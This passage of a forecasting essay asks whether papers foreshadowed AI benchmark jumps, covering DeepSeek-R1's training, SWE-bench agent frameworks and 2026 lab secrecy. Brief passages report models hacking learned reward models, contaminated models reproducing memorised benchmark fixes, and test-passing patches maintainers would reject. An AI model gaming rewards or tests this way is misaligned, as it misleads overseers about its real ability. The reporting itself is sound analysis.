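| 1. Fine-tune the base model on several thousand readable long solutions | 59.0% | 71.7% |
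| 2. Reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| 3. Fine-tune the base model afresh on about 600,000 correct solutions from stage 2 and 200,000 other examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 4. More reinforcement learning, with reward models for helpfulness and safety on general questions | 79.8% | 83.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 was much more usable than R1-Zero but only about 2 points better on AIME. Nearly all of its mathematical ability came from the simplest part of its training. R1 also scored slightly higher on AIME than the December version of o1, which had 79.2%.

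### Did DeepSeek learn from o1?

R1-Zero may not have learned to reason from rewards alone. DeepSeek trained its base model on text from the web, and Guo and colleagues found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* raised the same caveat about how much of the result to credit to reinforcement learning.

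The longer paper reports a check in which the team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model was released in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could have collected o1's output. After training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. The model and the algorithm were both public before o1 appeared, so an outside team could have run this experiment in August 2024 and had a striking result a few weeks before the announcement, if it had known that thousands of steps were worth paying for.

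A cheap pilot study could also have used the wrong model and convinced researchers that the method did not work. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and their solutions became repetitive as they got longer. Substantial gains appeared only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Qwen2-Math-7B's success suggests that a base model with plenty of mathematics in its training could partly make up for its smaller size.

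### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

Guo and colleagues also reported two failures, both with methods that had looked promising in print.

DeepSeek's researchers gave three reasons for dropping process reward models. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, since automatic labels are unreliable and human ones don't scale. Third, the model being trained can hack the reward by finding outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model to close each loophole takes more compute and complicates the process. They avoided learned outcome reward models in R1-Zero's training for the same reason. Peiyi Wang, one of R1's core contributors, had already worked on process reward models as lead author of *Math-Shepherd*.

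The other method that failed was Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero uses in board games. The team split answers into parts and used a value model, which estimates how promising a partial solution is, to guide a search through them. They then trained the language model and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the process. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. When the team limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions, and they struggled to train a value model precise enough to guide it. They cautioned that these failures do not prove that either method cannot work.

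### The earlier papers against the recipe

| Method | In print by | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the final answer alone | October 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions | March 2022 | No | Yes, in stage 3 |
| Majority voting | March 2022 | Optional, adds 9 points on AIME | Optional, adds 7 points on AIME |
| Process reward models | November 2022 | No | No |
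| Search among partial solutions | May 2023 | No | No |
| GRPO | February 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The third stage of R1's training is nearly the same as the self-taught reasoning method that Zelikman and colleagues published, including the restart from the original model. Their method scored poorly on GSM8K, so a forecaster who ranked papers by their scores would have put this one near the bottom. But they tested it on a 6-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek's trouble with small models suggests that such a test was bound to understate the method.

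The DeepSeekMath paper was the closest match. Between it and R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced a learned reward model with a rule, skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions, raised the limit on output length and used a far larger model. None of these changes needed a new idea, but reinforcement learning had added only 4.9 points to DeepSeekMath's score on MATH, and nobody had published evidence that the changes would produce a rise of more than 50 points on a much harder exam.

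Process reward models were the most misleading signal, mainly because the evidence for them was easy to overgeneralize. In the clearest comparison at the time, Lightman and colleagues found that step-by-step feedback beat outcome feedback on MATH, but they used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Guo and colleagues agreed that process reward models are good at choosing solutions. The earlier DeepMind result, in which the two kinds of feedback did about equally well, was a better guide to what would happen in training, but any forecaster who noticed it saw it as a disappointing result on an easy benchmark.

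Researchers studying test-time compute were right that a model could gain a lot by using more of it, but their account of how was wrong, or at least incomplete. Most published measurements came from independent attempts or search. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Guo and colleagues found that voting among 16 GPT-4o attempts hardly helped, even though it used more tokens than R1 did. Independent attempts cannot build on each other, whereas a model can find and fix an error within one long solution. Aschenbrenner had come closest to anticipating this in June 2024, when he argued that models needed to learn to use much longer reasoning.

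Search may still be useful when a model can use much more compute. ARC Prize classified an early version of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, as using search and sampling, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. That version scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI with an average of 57 million tokens, while o1 scored 35% at its highest setting with 22,000.

OpenAI has not published o1's method either, so DeepSeek's paper shows that one recipe is sufficient, but o1's could differ. DeepSeek also knew that a model trained to reason at length could reach these scores, which no reader knew before September 2024. By February 2024, earlier papers had given the direction and the main parts of R1-Zero, but they reported better results for process rewards and tree search, which turned out to be the wrong choices.

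### The size of the gain

A forecaster might have done without the recipe if the papers had at least indicated how much a breakthrough would be worth. Almost a year after o1's release, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. It used the compute-equivalent gain, the unit Davidson and colleagues had used in 2023:

1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that relates each model's training compute to its score on a benchmark.
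2. Pair a reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from, such as o1 with GPT-4o.
3. Read off the curve how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that by the ordinary model's actual training compute.

In an invented example, the curve passes through 50% at compute *C*, 73% at 10*C*, 88% at 100*C* and 95% at 1,000*C*. If a model trained with compute *C* scores 50% and its reasoning version scores 73%, the gain is 10. The estimate becomes sensitive to small changes in score near the top of the curve, where a score of 95% instead of 88% raises the gain from 100 to 1,000.

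Epoch AI estimated a gain of about ninefold for o1 on GPQA Diamond. It also made estimates for the hardest MATH problems, a mock version of AIME, and another pair of models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of 10. In the Claude pair, the training and the longer reasoning at test time contributed about equally, or roughly a factor of three each if the total gain was tenfold.

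The factor of ten is best read as an order of magnitude, because the method has several weak points. Laboratories don't say which ordinary model a reasoning model came from, so the pairs are guesses. Few models have both a known score and an estimate of training compute, and some may have been trained on the test questions. The gain also depends on how long the reasoning model runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended reasoning on. The curve also ignores other improvements in training methods over the same period, and Epoch AI thought this could make the estimate too low.

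A reader of the 2023 papers could have expected a gain of that size. Villalobos and Atkinson expected extra test-time compute to replace about that much training compute on most language tasks, and Davidson and colleagues estimated gains of similar size or larger for several methods. Epoch AI judged the gain from reasoning models comparable to many earlier improvements of this kind. But the 2023 papers did not include a date for the next such gain or any indication that a single method would raise so many scores at once.

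### The breadth of the gain

Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning and ordinary models on every benchmark for which it had suitable pairs. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, and they gained more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Scores barely changed on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and on a test of writing short fiction. One likely reason is that a program can't check a story the way it can check a mathematical answer, which makes it much harder for laboratories to train models on stories. Images may also be part of the difficulty. Neither explanation fits every case, because reasoning models did better on another visual benchmark and on a test of open-ended creative answers. Epoch AI concluded that it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given test.

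Its sample probably overstates the method's benefits, since benchmark designers prefer questions with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning works best on those. R1's scores were similarly uneven. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model built from the same base, R1 went from 39.2% to 79.8% on AIME and from 59.1% to 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. It gained only 2.3 points on MMLU, where there was little room to improve, and lost 2.8 points on following instructions. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, so the comparison may understate the effect.

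ARC-AGI provided early evidence that the gain was not universal. On the benchmark's public puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2%, more than double GPT-4o's 9% but about the same as the 21% scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. ARC Prize found that o1-preview took an average of 4.2 minutes per puzzle, compared with 0.3 for Claude.

Papers published before 2024 gave a reader some idea of which scores would rise most. Villalobos and Atkinson had put the largest potential gains in tasks whose results are easy to check automatically, such as programs and formal proofs. The papers gave little indication of how broad the gains would be, because most of the work on verifiers and self-taught reasoning had used mathematics problems, with a few tests on code and everyday questions. Uesato and colleagues had warned that their findings about feedback might hold only in mathematics.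 A careful reader could have predicted a large gain on a benchmark like AIME, but would have had much less reason to expect the 27-point gain on graduate-level science questions that came with it.

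## 2022 to 2025: agent frameworks and software-engineering scores

The mathematics and science questions on which o1 and R1 gained most have one short answer. SWE-bench instead asks models to fix faults in large programs, which involves finding the faulty code, changing it, running it and often trying again. The frontier score on SWE-bench was 1.96% in October 2023, and less than two years later the best score on the cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, was about 75%. Over that time models improved, and researchers also built agent frameworks around them. The framework papers could have warned a forecaster of the rise only if the frameworks caused a good part of it.

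### The loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set the standard form of the loop inside most agent frameworks. Chain-of-thought prompting let a model reason but gave it no way to check facts. Earlier systems that chose actions, such as clicks on a shopping site, mostly did so without reasoning in words. ReAct alternates reasoning and acting. At each step, the model has a context, the record of everything it has done and seen so far, and chooses an action. ReAct expands the set of actions the environment allows, *A*, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all possible text. An action from *L* is a thought, which has no effect on the outside world and returns no observation but is added to the context for later steps to use.

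For factual questions, the model could take three actions on Wikipedia. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a page, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" submitted an answer. The table shows the steps for an invented question about whether the University of Chicago is older than the university where Alan Turing took his doctorate.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
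|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find where Turing took his doctorate | Search: Alan Turing | Five sentences that do not mention it |
| 2 | It may be further down the page | Lookup: doctorate | A sentence that names Princeton |
| 3 | Find when Princeton began | Search: Princeton University | Founded in 1746 |
| 4 | Find when Chicago began | Search: University of Chicago | Founded in 1890 |
| 5 | 1890 is later than 1746 | Finish: no | None |

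ReAct's results were mixed. With the largest version of PaLM, it scored 27.4% on questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, while chain of thought without any tools scored 29.4% and a majority vote among 21 chains of thought scored 33.4%. ReAct did better than chain of thought at checking factual claims, scoring 60.9% to 56.3%. In a text game about household tasks, it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points, with only one or two examples in the prompt. In the samples of work on the Wikipedia questions that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain of thought's, and the model using ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

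A fine-tuning experiment in the ReAct paper was a better sign of later progress than the headline scores. With smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned those models on 3,000 records of ReAct runs that had ended in the right answer, much as in self-taught reasoning, and ReAct became the best of the four. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every way of prompting the 62-billion-parameter one. A careful reader in October 2022 could have concluded that ReAct would work much better once developers trained models to use it.

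The game result has held up less well. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the gain to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, and found that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could disrupt it. If that is right, ReAct's largest published gain was a poor guide to how well it would do on tasks without a near-identical example.

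### Auto-GPT

Auto-GPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, put GPT-4 into a loop of this kind. Given a goal, the model split it into tasks, chose actions such as a web search, read the results and continued on its own. Auto-GPT became hugely popular within weeks, and similar programs such as BabyAGI appeared. Users soon complained that these programs repeated steps, strayed from the goal and ran up bills without finishing. The evidence is mostly such accounts, because SWE-bench did not exist yet, but there is little doubt that the programs failed at the long, open-ended jobs users gave them.

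Compounding errors explain much of the failure. If a model takes the right step 95% of the time and cannot recover from a wrong one, it completes a 30-step task with probability 0.95^30, or 21%. At 99% per step, the probability is 74%. A slightly more reliable model can therefore make a loop that looked hopeless useful. The tools also mattered, because Auto-GPT had few safeguards against the model's mistakes.

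People who took Auto-GPT as a sign that agents would soon do useful work were right about the direction but expected it too early. The first large gain on SWE-bench came a year later, with tools redesigned for the model, and high scores took another year and better models. Auto-GPT's popularity showed that people were interested in agents, not that agents were capable. The ReAct paper was the better guide in spring 2023 because it had already reported both the repetition and the remedy.

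### What SWE-agent changed

In October 2023, *SWE-bench* tested models without a loop. A keyword search picked files from the repository, and the model wrote its fix in one go. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search found none of the files that needed editing in almost half the problems. But Claude 2 solved only 4.8% even when given exactly the right files, and it did worse with more code in the prompt. A close reader could have noticed that Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, who had helped invent the loop in *ReAct*, had also worked on *SWE-bench*, and that nobody had yet tried the loop on the new benchmark.

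They were also on the team that tried it. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, kept the model fixed and redesigned what it could type and what it saw in return, which they called the agent-computer interface. They started from an ordinary Linux command line and made four main changes:

- Search commands list at most 50 matches. If there are more, the model gets a suggestion to narrow the search.
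- A file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time.
- An edit command replaces a range of lines in one step and shows the result. A program that checks syntax rejects any edit that would break the code.
- Observations older than the last five shrink to one line each, which keeps the context short.

Yang and colleagues measured how much each part contributed to performance on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite by changing one part at a time and using GPT-4 Turbo throughout.

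| Version of the interface | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No worked demonstration in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history kept | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

The search that showed one match at a time was modeled on the tools human programmers use. It did worse than no special search because the model paged through every match until it ran out of budget or context. With 300 problems, a score of 18% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smaller differences in the table may be chance. The evidence for the edit command is stronger. Even with it, more than half of the attempts on the full benchmark included a failed edit. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually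 succeeding, but only 57.2% after one failure, the kind of spiral Auto-GPT's users had described.

On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of tasks with keyword search and no agent loop, 11.0% with a loop and a plain command line, and 18.0% with SWE-agent. About half the gain came from the loop alone. On the full benchmark, SWE-agent scored 12.47%, which its team announced in March 2024, before the paper came out in May. Without a loop, the same model scored 1.31%, less than Claude 2 had scored in October 2023, so the jump did not come from a model that was better at writing fixes in a single attempt.

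Devin came out in the same month. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gave it a score of 13.86%. According to Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, the company tested the agent on a random quarter of the benchmark, about 570 problems, without telling it which files to edit. A sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, so the scores of Devin and SWE-agent could not be reliably distinguished. Because the start-up did not release Devin as open source, outsiders could not learn which of its parts mattered, but its result showed that SWE-agent's was not a fluke.

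### Agentless

In July 2024, a team at the University of Illinois asked whether a loop was necessary at all. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, argued that an agent can take 30 or 40 turns, that each wrong turn affects the later ones, and that models are poor at noticing when they have been misled. Their system never lets the model decide what to do next. It follows a fixed sequence:

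1. Show the model the bug report and a list of the repository's files, and ask which files look suspicious. Add files whose text resembles the report.
2. Show it only the names and headers of the classes and functions in those files, have it pick the relevant ones, and then ask for the exact places to edit. Draw four sets of places.
3. Draw 10 candidate fixes for each set, 40 in all.
4. Have the model write tests that reproduce the bug, and keep one that does so when run on the unrepaired code.
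5. Discard fixes that break the most existing tests or fail the new one, and submit the most common of the rest.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 a problem, while SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% at $2.53. Several commercial systems scored higher, up to 43%, but Agentless beat every open-source agent. Its last three steps amount to many attempts, an automatic check and a majority vote, an approach familiar from mathematics. The check was unreliable, since only 94 of the 213 tests that reproduced the reported bug passed once Xia and colleagues applied the correct human fix.

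In spring 2024, a forecaster could have credited the agent loop for progress, but would have had to reconsider in July. Both SWE-agent and Agentless showed the model a small, relevant piece of the code and caught its errors by running checks. The existing evidence on verifiers was therefore about as relevant to SWE-bench as the evidence on agents.

### The scores, and what caused them

The score history covers three versions of the benchmark. The 2024 scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), except those of SWE-agent and Devin.

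| Date | System | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, keyword search | Full | 1.96% |
| March 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | Full | 12.47% |
| March 2024 | Devin | Random quarter of full | 13.86% |
| August 2024 | Best on the leaderboard | Full | 20% |
| August 2024 | Best on the leaderboard | Lite | 43% |
| August 2024 | Agentless with GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, custom framework | Verified | 70.2% |
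| August 2025 | Best reported | Verified | 74.9% |
| Late 2025 | Best reported | Verified | 80.9% |

Part of the rise came from the change of benchmark version. Agentless with GPT-4o scored 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on Verified, so removing flawed problems doubled the same system's score. OpenAI found that scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if the discarded problems were impossible rather than just hard. A line from 1.96% to 33.2% would exaggerate the progress in 2024 by about a factor of two.

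The next table compares frameworks running the same model, to separate the framework's effect from the model's. The Verified figures come from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for Epoch AI.

| Model | Version | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Lite | 2.7%, keyword search | 28.3%, CodeR (a multi-agent system) |
| GPT-4o | Lite | 18.3%, SWE-agent | 32.0%, Agentless |
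| GPT-4o | Verified | 23%, SWE-agent | 33.2%, Agentless |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 62.3%, standard set-up | 70.2%, custom framework |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | Verified | 33%, Epoch AI's set-up | 57.6%, Agentless |

Other comparisons hold the framework fixed. With SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of Lite, GPT-4o 18.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23.0%, so in mid-2024 a better model added at most five points. A year later the differences were much larger. *New Finance Agent Benchmark Released*, from the model-testing company Vals AI, reports that with SWE-agent's tools, GPT-4o solved 27.2% of Verified, GPT-4.1 47.4% and o3 49.8%.

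The most informative test used almost no framework. In July 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. The model writes a shell command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats, with no special tools for searching, viewing or editing files. According to the news list on the SWE-bench website, it scored 65% on Verified. It was running Claude Sonnet 4, and the best of the more elaborate frameworks were scoring about 70% at the time. A plain shell loop had earlier taken GPT-4 Turbo to 11% on Lite. In February 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the same minimal loop as mini-SWE-agent.

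Frameworks still affected scores. A post from SWE-bench (2025) put GPT-5 level with Claude Sonnet 4 in the minimal loop, which suggests a score of about 65%, while OpenAI had reported 74.9% with its own set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which covers a later benchmark, likewise found that GPT-5.4 scored higher in OpenAI's own coding tool than in a framework with only a command line. When Epoch AI upgraded its tools and token limits in February 2026, the scores of the models it re-tested rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

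Brand and Denain concluded that the framework determines the score as much as the model does. This fits the differences between entries at one date, especially in 2024, but not the rise over time. Frameworks produced most of the gain between October 2023 and August 2024, while the models used changed little. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the score more than doubled and the simplest framework nearly caught up with the best, so most of that gain came from better models.

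The two causes are not fully separate, because laboratories had begun training models to act as agents. R1's scores fit this explanation, since it did far better in Agentless, which needs no tool use, than in Epoch AI's set-up, where Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools properly. Early results also showed that frameworks helped some models more than others. Without an agent loop, Claude 3 Opus scored 4.3% on Lite and GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.7%, but in SWE-agent Claude 3 Opus scored 13.0% and GPT-4 Turbo 18.0%. Because the gain depended on the model, a forecaster could not simply add a framework's published gain to a new model's score.

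The framework papers were less useful as early indicators than their results suggest. SWE-agent and Devin appeared together with their record scores, so they were coincident indicators of the 2024 jump. ReAct was a leading indicator, published 17 months before the jump, but its scores did not indicate how large the jump would be. A direct test could have given a much better early warning. GPT-4 Turbo went on sale in November 2023, and testing it in a plain shell loop on 300 problems would have cost at most $1,200 at SWE-agent's spending limit of $4 a problem. For the gains of 2025, SWE-agent's record of botched edits was useful evidence that models were failing in ways that training might fix, but it did not show how soon laboratories would fix them.

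### Computer use

OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues released in April 2024, tests the same kind of loop on an ordinary desktop. A system sees the screen, moves the mouse or types, and sees the screen again, on each of 369 tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. Scripts check the final state of the computer. The best model at release completed 12.2% of the tasks and people completed 72.4%. OpenAI reported 38.1% in January 2025 for a model it had trained to use a computer, and Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

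Better models probably explain most of the rise here, because the systems still worked by looking, clicking and looking again, although there is no comparison as clean as the one with mini-SWE-agent. The timing is also similar, since the loop was published well before models could use it reliably, and the scores climbed when developers trained models for the task.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

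OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. It gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One was flawed tests. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It judged 59.4% of them, or about 82, defective. Some tests required details that were not in the problem description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for fixes to separate bugs. The defective problems make up 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. A model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%.

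The other reason was contamination: models had seen test problems or their solutions in training. SWE-bench draws on public code, and half of the problems in Verified date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI had one model try to get memorised material out of three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes published after the code it was repairing.

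Scores since then have exceeded what a model should be able to reach without memorized solutions. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent. If that run used all 500 problems, the model failed 15, so it must have solved at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI considered defective. Memorization is the most likely explanation for many of these, although repairs to the tests may account for some.

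Even a patch that passes the tests legitimately may not be a usable fix. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, paid maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review patches from models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The maintainers would have rejected many patches that had passed the tests, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

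The defects weaken some parts of the series much more than others. GPT-5.2's 31 suspicious solutions account for about 6 points, as much as the whole rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in late 2025, so that rise is almost no evidence of greater ability. The rise from 33% to 75% in the year before is seven times as large. Contamination probably inflated it, but OSWorld scores also rose over roughly the same period, on tasks where a memorised patch is no help. Comparisons that hold the model fixed are least affected. GPT-4 Turbo had the same training data when it solved 2.7% of Lite as when it solved 18.0%, so the withdrawal barely weakens the evidence that frameworks drove the first jump.

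## 2025 and 2026: whether papers still show what is coming

Most of the later gains on SWE-bench came from better models, and laboratories publish much less about training models than researchers publish about agent frameworks. Three jumps between July 2025 and September 2026 show how much a reader of published research could still have known in advance.

### Three jumps

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six problems, worth seven points each, in which contestants write full proofs. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 of the 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, and was trained by reinforcement learning on the results of those checks. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.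 A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points with language models that read the problems in English and wrote prose proofs within the contest's time limit.

The silver medal score was a leading indicator of the gold medals a year later, but it was a poor guide to the method, because a program can't check a prose proof as it checks one in Lean. DeepSeek-R1's recipe did not carry over directly either, since a proof has no final answer to match. Lightman and colleagues' work on judging written steps was closer. DeepSeek published the first detailed public recipe, DeepSeekMath-V2, four months after the gold medals. In it, one model learns to judge whole written proofs, and its verdicts become the reward for a model that writes them. The R1 team had avoided learned rewards of this kind because models find ways to fool them, so a reader who assumed that problem was permanent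 would have ruled out a method that worked within the year.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It puts a system into small games without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules by acting. The best score at release was 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own context management, which controls how much of the earlier steps a model can still see.

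Published research indicated the direction of this jump, but not its size or date. Researchers had published the idea behind the last 37 points. SWE-agent shortened old observations in 2024, and it scored 3 points lower on SWE-bench Lite when it kept the full history. Nobody could have inferred from that difference that context management would add 37 points on a different test two years later. The earlier rise to 62.7% presumably came from better models, and the papers on agent loops did not indicate how fast models would improve inside those loops.

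The third case is FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and by September 2026 the tier was saturated. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores do not cover exactly the same questions. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers had been public since January 2025, six months before Tier 4 launched.

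Tier 4 may not have been a trend break at all. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and according to Epoch AI its frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Ordinary models had managed 6. Indexes of this kind treat a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of capability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*c* − *d*)/*s*))

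where *c* is the model's capability, *d* the benchmark's difficulty and *s* how gradually scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The table takes an invented benchmark with *d* = 157 and *s* = 3 and lets capability grow at exactly 14 points a year.

| Half-years since launch | Capability | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 5% |
| 1 | 155 | 34% |
| 2 | 162 | 84% |
| 3 | 169 | 98% |

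A straight line through the first two scores gives 63% for the third, which is 21 points too low, even though capability stayed on its trend. Tier 4 rose at about this speed. ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to 62.7% in six months, which is harder to explain by steady growth.

### What the laboratories keep back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers before publication and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. Such an embargo would remove much of the advance notice a paper could give, because a laboratory can train and release a model in that time.

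Developers publish a system card with most major models, setting out test results and safety findings. These cards usually include little detail on training data, model size or the reinforcement learning behind the scores. They are coincident indicators because they show how good a model is at the time of its release.

In November 2026 Anthropic let METR publish an outside assessment of its research but removed much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing what drives the company's speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the material commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If he is right, laboratories have the most reason to hide the methods that would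 be most useful to forecasters.

The main exception has been Chinese laboratories that release their models' weights, and DeepSeek's papers are the clearest example. These laboratories tend to publish their recipes after the frontier score has risen. One can roughly estimate the delay from Epoch AI's table of index scores by finding the first record-setting model that had already scored higher than the one a paper describes.

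| Model | Released | ECI | First higher record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 to 9 months |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

Each score is uncertain by two or three points, which is about two months either way at 14 points a year. R1's delay is also longer if counted from OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024. Even so, a paper released with any of these models would have explained how to reach a level that closed laboratories had already passed. It could still help predict gains on benchmarks where nobody had yet applied the method.

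### Signs outside the papers

Press leaks about OpenAI's Strawberry project appeared two months before o1. In 2026 the early signs came mainly from companies' own figures and from people who analysed them. Most of these signs concerned whether AI had begun to speed up AI research, which could push up the trend on many benchmarks at once.

Revenue was one such sign. By May, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. He also noted that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic's share of it grows. If one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second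 and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

Code output was more direct evidence. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined what this implied for a researcher's total output, since coding is only part of the job. Assuming each line was as good and as concise as before, he estimated a gain of more than twofold from coding agents in every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed with him. The assumption about code quality and length is the obvious weak point, because coding agents can write longer code to do the same work.

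Anthropic then published a measure of automation. It divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, the share of tasks that Claude led, meaning that it did most of the task and a person approved the result, went 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26% from March to August 2026. No task was fully automated. Claude-based ratings agreed exactly with staff ratings 59% of the time, while two members of staff agreed with each other only 35% of the time. The upward trend is therefore fairly credible, but the series covers only six months at one company, which decided how to apply the scale and did the rating with its own models. The series also measures who does the work, so a forecaster still has to guess how much faster the work goes.

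Official wording was a less dependable guide. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, but also said in the private version that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public sentence was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to twofold.

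In May, the outside reviewer METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that the report's staff survey was small and loosely framed, and that its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR identified this gap about six months before it published an estimate of the speedup.

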